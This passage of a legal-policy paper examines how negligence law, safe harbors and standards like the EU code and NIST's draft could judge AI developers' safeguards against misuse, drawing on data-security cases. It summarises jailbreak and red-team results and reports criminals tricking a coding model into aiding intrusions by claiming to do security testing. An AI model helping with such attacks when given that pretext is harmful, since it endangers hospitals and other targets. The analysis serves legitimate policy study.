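An earlier study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, seems more favorable. It compared the third draft of the code with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the safety and security measures. CSET, by contrast, says the final chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because a company can mention outside testing without giving the testers the access that the code requires. The study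 is better evidence that the measures are feasible than that companies comply with them.

### NIST's draft guideline

NIST's AI Safety Institute published the first draft of its misuse guideline, AI 800-1, in July 2024. Its seven objectives are to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about the risks. Under each objective, the draft recommends specific practices, such as deciding in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable and having testers attack the safeguards.

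| | EU code | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit on risk | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer |
| Release above that limit | Prohibited for signatories | Discouraged |
| Who sees the test results | The AI Office in detail; the public in summary, if necessary | Whoever the developer chooses to tell |
| If a developer does not follow it | It must show that it complies with the Act in another way, or risk a fine | No penalty, but a plaintiff may use it as evidence |

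Dozens of companies, researchers and advocacy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, commented on NIST's first draft. Some objected that the draft suited companies that run models on their own servers better than those that publish their weights. Others wanted NIST to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what criminals can already do with search engines and existing models.

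The second draft, from January 2025, gave marginal risk more attention and added material on open models, the role of other companies in the supply chain, and cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It still left each developer to set its own limit, so a company could claim to follow the guideline whether it tolerated a 60% success rate in simulated break-ins or only 30%.

Days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked the executive order that had asked NIST for the guideline. NIST took comments until March 2025, and the administration later renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

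### How a voluntary guideline reaches a courtroom

A voluntary guideline can still influence a negligence case. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider construction safety codes that lacked the force of law. An expert witness can use such a document to show that people in the field knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. Like industry custom, the document is not conclusive evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care.

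If the victims of the power-grid attack sued in an American court, they could use NIST's recommendation to test safeguards before release as evidence that the developer should have done so. The developer would reply that the guideline is an unfinished draft and does not specify the test that would have revealed the weakness. Compliance is easier to show when a guideline is more general, so it should also count less in the developer's favor.

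Legislatures can give a guideline more legal weight, as Texas did by tying one of its defenses to a different NIST framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their own frameworks. If a developer writes in its framework that it will follow AI 800-1, the state can penalize it for breaking that promise, even though NIST cannot.

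The EU code could serve as a benchmark in the same lawsuit. It does not bind an American court, but a developer that had agreed to outside testing in Europe would struggle to argue that such testing was impractical in the United States. If the developer had tested the model for the European market but ignored the results when releasing it elsewhere, the victims could also argue that it knew about the danger.

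## Two decades of reasonable security rules: real protection or box-ticking

Since the early 2000s, American companies that hold personal data have faced growing legal pressure to take reasonable steps against criminals who want to steal it. Regulators and legislators have tried most of the measures now proposed for AI developers, including case-by-case enforcement, published frameworks, certificates and safe harbors.

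### How the FTC gave "reasonable security" a meaning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a statute that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention computers. Its first data-security cases accused companies of breaking promises about privacy. From 2005 it also argued that weak security could be unfair even if a company had broken no promise. Under a 1994 amendment, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

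The FTC filed complaints listing what each company had failed to do, nearly always settled, and published the documents, rather than writing a general rule on security. By August 2015 it had brought more than 50 cases, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that lawyers had come to read these settlements much as they read case law. But a settlement shows only what the agency thinks the law requires, because no judge has ruled on it.

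The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle with the FTC, which alleged that hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's maker. Wyndham did not watch for the malware from the first attack, and it reappeared in the second on the systems of more than 30 hotels.

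In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The Third Circuit knew of no authority for this and relied on the negligence rule that a company can be liable for a crime it made easier and should have foreseen. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were sloppy about banana peels. The court answered that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

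Wyndham's more serious objection was that nobody had told it what security the law required. The court held that the company only had to be able to foresee that a judge might find its conduct unlawful. The statute calls for weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security, which is close to the Hand formula, and the court accepted that some cases would be borderline. Wyndham's case was not one of them, because the FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points, not a weak one. The FTC had also published a nonbinding guide for businesses in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices, and the judges thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its conduct might be unlawful.

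The ruling let the FTC's case continue without deciding whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable. Wyndham settled that December and paid no fine, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this statute. It agreed to 20 years of obligations, including annual audits of how it protected card data. If an auditor certified that Wyndham met the payment-card industry's standard, the FTC would treat the company as having the security program the settlement required.

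### An order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested for cancer. In 2005 the billing manager, or possibly someone else, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer. She shared her documents folder, which later held a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. LabMD had a policy against such programs, along with training, firewalls and network monitoring, yet LimeWire stayed on the computer until 2008. Tiversa, a security company, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were downloading it. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

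The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The court identified negligence law as the source of the FTC's standard and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had fallen short of it, but held that the order was unenforceable. Violating the order could cost LabMD up to $41,484 per violation or per day, so the company had to be able to tell what the order required.

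The judges imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD lacked a particular safeguard. An expert for the FTC would testify that a reasonable program needs it, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would testify that it doesn't. The judge hearing the complaint could not tell from the order who was right. Requiring the safeguard anyway would rewrite the order, and the FTC might then return to ask for others until the court was managing LabMD's business.

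Courts handle disagreement among experts in ordinary negligence trials, where juries decide whether a company should pay for harm it has already caused. But a judge enforcing an order punishes disobedience, so the order has to be clear in advance. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law blog, the FTC had a weak case and the opinion could have been worse for the agency.

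The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, who ran its consumer-protection bureau, said that its recent orders required specific safeguards such as encryption and access controls. The orders also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and a senior executive to certify compliance every year.

People who want a court to make an AI developer safer will face the same problem. Florida's attorney general is seeking an injunction against OpenAI. The *LabMD* ruling does not bind Florida's courts, but an injunction there must also be specific. A judge could enforce an order to check new accounts against banned users' phone numbers much more easily than an order to have reasonable safeguards.

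### Ohio's defense and its imitators

In 2018, Ohio tried to make "reasonable" security more predictable. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has an affirmative defense to a lawsuit over a data breach if it created, maintained and complied with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. These frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework and the controls published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). The program has to suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

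The defense works only against tort claims, such as negligence, and not against statutory or contract claims (Dickinson Wright, *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure*). Under Locke Lord's (2018) reading of the act, following selected industry norms amounts to reasonable security. But NIST does not certify compliance with its framework, so a defendant may need experts to prove that it conformed. The word "reasonably" also brings back some of the uncertainty that the defense was meant to remove. California's attorney general had instead set a minimum in a 2016 report, which said that a company lacked reasonable security if it omitted any applicable CIS control.

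Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) and Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) describe how other states have departed from Ohio's law, both in what they require of companies and in the legal protection they offer in return.

| State | What the company must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Follow a program based on a recognized framework | A defense to tort claims |
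| Utah | The same, or follow its own program that meets the statute's requirements; act on known threats | A defense to a wider range of claims |
| Iowa | Follow a framework and spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on security | A defense to tort claims |
| Connecticut | Follow a framework and catch up with changes within six months | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Texas | Follow a framework; have fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages |
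| Nevada | Comply with the payment-card standard, if it accepts cards | No damages, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Tennessee and Nebraska | Avoid gross negligence and willful misconduct | No liability in class actions |

Iowa's spending condition is hard to justify. On Quinn Emanuel's reading, a company that could lose $5 million in a breach has to spend at least $5 million on security to qualify. If the chance of such a breach is 10% a year, even perfect security would prevent only $500,000 a year in expected losses, so the Hand formula would not require spending $5 million. Tennessee and Nebraska, by contrast, do not require a security program.

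Governors vetoed similar bills in Florida and West Virginia in 2024. Florida's Ron DeSantis worried that the bill would encourage companies to do "the minimum when protecting consumer data", according to the National Law Review's *Current Trends in Data Breach Notification Laws* (2025). Van der Merwe and colleagues have the same worry about safe harbors for AI.

Little is known about whether Ohio's law works, and there seems to be no published study of whether it has reduced breaches. Several years after the law passed, its co-sponsor Bob Hackett told Government Technology that he didn't know of any court that had tested it. The lack of rulings might mean that the law's defense discourages lawsuits, as Ohio's legislators hoped, or that companies do not find it useful. IAPP's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* notes that the law has no enforcement mechanism, so companies will probably comply only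 if they value the defense. Tony Sager of CIS, which publishes one of the qualifying frameworks, said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security because of such laws.

Congress offered health care a smaller reward. Under a law signed in January 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services must consider whether a hospital or other regulated organization had recognized security practices in place for the previous twelve months. If so, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement, but patients can still sue. The twelve-month condition is sensible because a hospital can't qualify by writing a policy after an attack. The department has also said it wants evidence that the practices are in active use.

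The department does not appear to have published figures on how often this has reduced a penalty. The prospect of a shorter audit also gives hospitals little reason to improve their security. In November 2024 the department's inspector general reported that its audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements in the health-privacy rules, none of them about technical or physical safeguards.

### Target's certificate

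The payment-card standard is much more specific than anything the FTC asked of Wyndham. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies introduced it in 2004, and shops have to follow it under their contracts with banks. Its twelve main requirements include firewalls, encryption, monitoring and regular testing. An approved assessor, usually hired by the shop itself, checks each of the largest shops every year.

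The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. That November, hackers got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached the cash registers and copied the details of about 40 million payment cards. Target had recently bought software to detect such attacks. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2014 that the software had raised alarms but Target's security staff had not acted on them. The company started a serious investigation only after the Justice Department contacted it in mid-December.

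The standard's supporters reply that a company can pass in September and break the rules by November. Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when it was breached. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because investigators who know that a breach happened will look until they find a fault. Treating every breach as proof of non-compliance also makes it impossible to use a breach as evidence against the standard. After hackers broke into the payment processor Heartland, for example, Visa took the company off its list of compliant firms.

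Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant within a year of passing. That is a good reason not to give a certificate much weight, since it describes the company only on the day of the assessment.

In December 2014 a federal judge allowed banks to sue Target for negligence, citing their allegations that it had switched off some security features and ignored warnings. The defense Ohio later created would have done little for a company in Target's position, because Ohio accepts the payment-card standard only if the company also follows another framework, and the company must have complied with its own security program. Nevada's law requires no second framework, so Target could have centered its defense there on the September certificate.

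### Programs that look like compliance

Employment law provides a longer record of how courts treat such programs. US law bans discrimination but barely specifies what employers must do to prevent it, and companies responded with policies, training and grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether the structures worked. Judges did this more often when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on things judges could not observe directly. A judge who can't tell whether a misuse filter works might similarly rely on the document that describes it.

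The opinions show how judges reasoned, but they don't measure how much discrimination there was, and they leave out the many cases that settled. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) tracked results at 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress was followed by broader gains. Some programs were therefore more than box-ticking, but a court that checked only whether an employer had a program would not have known which.

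The law professor Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to technology companies in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Drawing partly on interviews, he described privacy programs that produced assessments, policies and training records but had little influence on what engineers built. Vendors sold software that they promised would automate compliance. Waldman's interviewees were not a random sample, and he did not measure whether companies whose programs influenced engineers least harmed more people.

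For example, a 2012 FTC order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had been effective over the two years to February 2017. During that period, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

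### Evidence for open standards

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), based on interviews with nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. The officers said the vagueness of the FTC's standard helped them. They couldn't tell their managers that the work was finished, because the next case might go further than the last, and they used this uncertainty to win funding and a say in product design. They also credited state laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, because the resulting headlines got executives' attention.

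Nine admired officers' accounts of their own work can show that an open standard can produce a serious program, but not that it usually does. Waldman also talked to engineers, who may see less of the privacy office than its head thinks, so both accounts could be true of the same company.

In *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), David Thaw examined whether the type of rule was related to breaches. He interviewed chief information security officers and compared reported breaches at organizations under different rules. Hospitals and banks had to assess their own risks and design security programs to address them, while many other companies faced little more than state breach notification laws. Thaw found that organizations under both kinds of regulation did better, and concluded that the combination works better than either kind alone.

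Thaw could count only breaches that somebody had discovered and disclosed. Banks and hospitals also differ from other companies in their budgets, data and the criminals they attract, so the rules may not explain the difference in breaches. His study supports combining a flexible duty with outside pressure, but it can't show how much the combination improves safety.

Research on the notification laws alone is discouraging. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) compared changes in states that adopted such laws with changes elsewhere over the same period. It found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. The estimates were precise enough that the study probably did not miss a large effect. An earlier study by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by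 about 6%. Both findings could be right if warned customers protected themselves while companies changed little.

Breach notification laws are supposed to work partly by driving customers away from careless companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) found no evidence that demand fell at a major US retailer after a large breach. That is only one retailer, but it suggests that publicity may not punish companies much. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) reports signs that European organizations took security more seriously after the EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016. That regulation also allowed heavy fines, so the notification duty may not be the cause.

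The new state AI laws rely heavily on publicity too, and the revisions to AI developers' frameworks suggest that it is no stronger there.

### What made the difference

The privacy officers could use the FTC's vagueness because they believed the FTC might act. It created that impression with only about 40 employees working on privacy and data security, the number it gave Congress in 2019. It published its complaints, and a company that settled usually spent 20 years under an order. Without an active enforcer, a privacy officer can't use a vague duty to put pressure on managers.

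It also mattered whether anyone tested whether the safeguards worked. Target's assessor could confirm that the company monitored its network, but a staged attack would have been more likely to show that nobody acted on the alarms. In 2021 the FTC rewrote its security rule for financial companies to require yearly attempts to break into their systems, unless they monitor those systems continuously. Passing an equivalent test would be much harder for an AI developer than writing a policy against fraud. Outsiders might try 1,000 times to get forged supplier emails from the model, then count how many attempts succeeded and how many of the testers' accounts the developer closed.

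Standards also have to keep up with criminals. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* notes that the hackers who broke into Home Depot in 2014 used a variant of the malware from the Target breach. They got in about four months after Target's breach became public. Even if a revised framework had come out the day the news broke, a company under Ohio's rule would still have had eight months left to comply when the hackers got in. People can share a new jailbreak within hours. Utah's rule is better suited to such threats because a company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat and did nothing.

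Outsiders often noticed what companies had missed. Wyndham learned of the second attack from customers' complaints and the third from a credit card company. Outsiders can have bad motives, as Tiversa did, so a regulator should check what they report. But a developer that bans researchers for testing its safeguards loses a source of warnings. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test safeguards in good faith.

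### Where AI misuse is different

Wyndham had to keep criminals out of its computers, but a model developer gives the fraudster access as a customer, and his request for an invoice may look the same as an honest one. Strong passwords and encryption barely affect hotel guests, whereas a filter strict enough to stop most forged invoices will also block some real ones. Security engineers also had well-understood remedies for most of Wyndham's faults, while many AI safeguards are still brittle. A court can therefore more easily call a missing firewall unreasonable than a filter that stopped only six frauds in ten.

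Wyndham's customers had given it their card details, so it had an obvious reason to protect them, but the hospital in the supplier fraud had no dealings with the developer. Wyndham could also change its passwords after an attack, while a developer that has published its model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

AI developers are easier to supervise in some ways. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could test all of them. A developer that runs its own model can improve the safeguards for every customer at once, which Wyndham could not do for about 90 independently owned hotels.

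The hardest difference to deal with is that model misuse leaves less evidence than data breaches do. Quinn Emanuel cites figures showing 3,158 data breaches in the United States in 2024, and card companies can often trace stolen numbers to the shop that lost them. A hospital attacked through fraudulent emails may never learn that a model wrote them. Catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics. If five developers each had a 1% chance of enabling one in a given year, there would be about one every 20 years on average. A rule that halved the risk would reduce that to one every 40 years, and legislators could wait decades without learning whether it had worked.

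## The evidence that decides whether steps were reasonable

A court judging one developer after one attack needs evidence about that developer, because national statistics on misuse are of little help. Most of that evidence is in the developer's own files.

### Knowledge, promises and warnings

The most damaging evidence is usually proof that the developer knew of a particular danger. Cox lost its safe harbor largely because of its managers' emails, and the Tumbler Ridge families have a stronger case because OpenAI's staff had discussed the shooter's account. Proof that a developer knew criminals use AI in general shows only that harm was foreseeable. Knowing about one dangerous user changes both sides of the Hand formula, because that user is much more likely than average to cause harm and closing one account is almost no burden.

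The log of what the user asked and what the model answered can show how much the company could have known. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that courts should treat such logs as the main evidence when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, causes harm. In a misuse case, the log would also show whether the user had to trick the model or only had to ask. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts use a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. When a model is hosted, only its developer holds this evidence. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on his own computer, perhaps nobody has a log.

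A company's own policies can help either side. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a litigator's advice to companies, warns that plaintiffs can turn a public commitment to best practices into a duty that the company set for itself and then failed to meet. It recommends realistic policies that the company can show it has carried out.

How a company tested its model can matter as much as the result. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google model. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. To settle this, a jury would need the original test plan and any messages in which staff asked for more time, besides the test scores.

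Once a company has been warned about a weakness, it can no longer plead ignorance, and any delay in fixing the weakness counts against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A developer that offers researchers no such channel should get little credit for not having heard about a weakness, because negligence depends on what the company should have known, including what researchers would have told it.

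### Later fixes

After an accident, a company often adds a precaution that would have prevented it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using such a fix to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. A fix is also weak proof of earlier carelessness, since the company may have learned about the danger from the accident.

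The exception for disputes about feasibility gives a developer a reason to concede that it could have checked new accounts against banned users' payment cards, and to argue only that the check was not worth its cost. Plaintiffs may also use a fix to contradict a witness.

The rule covers only fixes made after the injury at issue in the lawsuit. Because one change to a hosted model affects every user, the rule can cover the same fix in one lawsuit but not in another. If a developer tightens a filter on March 1, someone injured in February cannot use the change to prove fault, but someone injured in April can use it to show that the developer already knew about the danger.

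Which evidence is admissible also depends on the court. The Raine family may be able to use the parental controls as evidence in California's state courts, but a federal court would generally exclude them. The EU's product liability directive is milder than the federal rule. Under the directive, a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version came out later, but it can still consider the improvement as evidence.

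Many American courts also treat a repair differently from the investigation that led to it. A jury might not hear that a developer began checking payment cards in June, but might still read its internal report from May explaining that an attacker had regained access because the developer didn't check cards. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason not to write such a report.

### How lawsuits discourage testing

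In discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can obtain a developer's test results, risk assessments and internal messages. This gives developers the incentive not to measure risks that van der Merwe and colleagues described. Ramakrishnan adds that test results may help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and that evidence that the company knew of the risk can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but American regulators can require them to test and disclose much more than they can require of AI developers.

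If a test finds a flaw that engineers can fix in a day, the developer can fix it and gain a record of diligence. A test is legally riskier when it might find a flaw that can't be fixed without delaying the model for months. The developer must then either accept the delay or release the model, leaving a document that proves it knew about the flaw. Developers are likely to face this choice often because many safeguards against misuse are brittle.

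Companies have responded to similar pressure after data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than sixty people who help companies respond to cyberattacks. It found that lawyers often told investigators to write no report, or to leave out recommendations, to keep this material from plaintiffs. In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for ordinary business reasons. The interviews do not show how many later breaches this secrecy caused, but a company would struggle to follow recommendations that were never written down.

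Legislatures could keep some safety work out of court. Since 2005 a federal statute has let hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient-safety organizations without making them available to patients' lawyers, who can still get the ordinary medical records. Plaintiffs also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a plane crash. A law on AI testing could similarly protect engineers' candid analysis while leaving the raw results and logs available to victims. A privilege that also covered the results and logs would let a developer hide a failed test by calling it safety research.

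To discourage developers from skipping tests, courts could also assume that missing results would have counted against the developer, as one of the Future of Life Institute's model bills proposes. This would work best if the law also specified which tests a developer should have run. Otherwise the developer can reply that it has no results because it had no duty to test.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem because, as Ramakrishnan points out, both of these dangers would remain. He adds that a developer might find it legally safer to publish a model's weights than to host the model, because hosting leaves logs, while victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which open model the attacker had used. Under negligence law, the victims could at least argue that publishing the weights was careless.

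His preferred remedy is regulation that has government officials or neutral outside experts ensure that developers investigate. This seems better than relying on privilege alone, since a developer cannot stay ignorant of a flaw that an outside examiner has reported to it.

### What developers can measure

The developer of a hosted model can measure how often its safeguards fail to stop attacks, how many harmless requests they block, and how much computing power they use. It can also count how many flagged accounts its staff reviewed and how many banned users it caught coming back. The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

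Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of the original system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of its successor, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the costs of the two systems.

| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 computer-generated attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters | People found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
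| Refusals | Rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The reduction in required computing power is the clearest improvement. The refusal figures are less certain. The 2025 increase was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. The 2026 figure covers everything the system flagged in a month of real traffic, which may include some dangerous requests.

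The attack figures come from different kinds of test, so they do not show how much safer the new system is. Cunningham and colleagues offer a better comparison because they had people attack both generations. They counted a weakness as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the older design, or 0.019 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.005 per thousand on the new one.

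That result is promising, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Outside experts also completely defeated an intermediate version, though with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but in February 2025 it also let the public attack the earlier system. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and one entry got detailed answers to all eight questions with a single general method. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week.

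The British government's AI Security Institute has tried to break many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The institute had found a general way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

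These hours measure only an expert's effort, and a novice would probably need much longer. Protection also varied by type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work, a researcher from the institute described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer accused of helping a hacker should therefore not get much credit for its biological safeguards.

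The institute found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Robustness depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defenses. This finding helps plaintiffs, because a developer can't easily blame weak safeguards on the state of the technology.

Comparisons between companies support the same argument. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no general method of beating them for less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok's weakest area cost $24 to break. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting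 only of defenses developers already use. A plaintiff could use that standard much as the barge owners used other tugs' radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The companies have since released newer models. In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, however. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 25% against the first model and 69% against the second. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failure, but the calculation shows why a filter works better when the developer also closes the accounts of people who repeatedly trigger it.

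Each of these groups uses its own test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare. In court, each side could therefore choose the test that suits it.

### From test scores to the Hand formula

The classifier figures show how a cheaper safeguard can change what the law requires. Consider a hypothetical developer that spends $100 million a year running its model, receives a billion requests, and loses $1 in business with each refusal. The 2025 system would cost it $27.5 million, with $23.7 million for computing and $3.8 million from refusals. The system's successor would cost $1.5 million, with $1 million for computing and $500,000 from refusals.

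Suppose that, without a filter, there is a 1% chance each year that the model helps someone carry out an attack causing $1 billion in harm, and that either filter would stop 95% of such attacks. Each filter would then prevent $9.5 million in expected losses a year if everyone it stopped gave up. Some of them would succeed by other means, such as another company's model, so the actual savings would be smaller.

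| Share of blocked attackers who succeed anyway | Expected loss avoided | 2025 system required? | 2026 successor required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 50% | $4.75 million | No | Yes |
| 90% | $0.95 million | No | No |

On these numbers, the law never required the original system. It does require the successor, unless more than about 84% of the blocked attackers would have succeeded anyway, so a developer that reasonably rejected the filter in 2025 could be negligent for rejecting it in 2026.

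Testing gives reasonable estimates of the filter's cost. Estimates of how many attacks it stops are rougher, because the 95% figure comes from tests with computer-generated prompts and a determined criminal may do better. Testing can't measure the yearly chance of an attack. The share of attackers who would succeed without the model is even harder to estimate, because nobody can rerun a crime with the model removed.

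The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard on a new hacking ability may therefore keep it from most criminals for only a few months. That delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. But the safeguard would do less good each month, so under the Hand formula a developer could have a duty to use it at launch but not a year later.

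If a criminal can get help from Grok for $24, as FAR.AI's results suggest, a competitor can argue that its own filter would prevent hardly any harm. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if courts accept it from all of them, none has to install a filter. A court could avoid this by asking what the filter would achieve if all comparable developers used it. But courts in negligence cases ordinarily consider one defendant at a time, so a legislature could solve the problem more simply by imposing the same requirement on all comparable developers.

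### What threat reports leave out

Several developers publish reports on the misuse they have caught. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, and threaten to publish it. Anthropic banned his accounts and built a new filter to detect similar activity. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The group had told the model that the work was legitimate security testing.

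These reports show that monitoring can uncover serious attacks that refusal training missed. They also show its limits, since both groups had broken into some targets before Anthropic stopped them. A hospital that suffered a similar attack in 2026 could use the reports to prove that the developer should have foreseen it, so a company takes some legal risk by publishing them.

Outsiders cannot tell how much misuse a developer missed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That could be most of the networks using its models for serious harm, or a small fraction. The reports also give little information on how many innocent users lost their accounts. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report lacked the technical details they needed to check it.

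Independent investigations could help estimate how much misuse a developer's monitoring catches. Suppose police and security firms trace 20 criminal groups to a developer's model without the developer's help, and the developer had already banned five of them. That suggests its monitoring catches about a quarter of such groups. The true share may be lower, because careless criminals are easier for both investigators and the developer to find. Investigators also often cannot tell that a criminal used a model.

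A staged test like the one for forged supplier emails would give a better measure if the developer's staff did not know which accounts belonged to testers. A threat report would be much more informative if it included the share of the testers' accounts that the developer closed.

### One attack under every regime

In a hypothetical case, a developer bans a man in March for asking its model to help him break into companies' networks. In April he opens a new account with the same payment card. He says he is a security tester, and over three weeks the model helps him find a way into a hospital's computers. The developer's software flags the account twice, but nobody reviews it.

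In May he locks the hospital's systems and demands a ransom. The hospital closes for six days and loses $20 million. A patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The developer had promised in its safety framework to keep banned users out. Two competitors were already comparing new customers' payment cards with those of banned users. The same check would have cost this developer $200,000 a year, and it starts doing it in June.

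| Regime | Test | Decisive evidence | Who must prove it | What compliance buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the developer owe the victim a duty and fail to take reasonable care? | The reused card, the unread flags, competitors' checks | The victim | Evidence of care |
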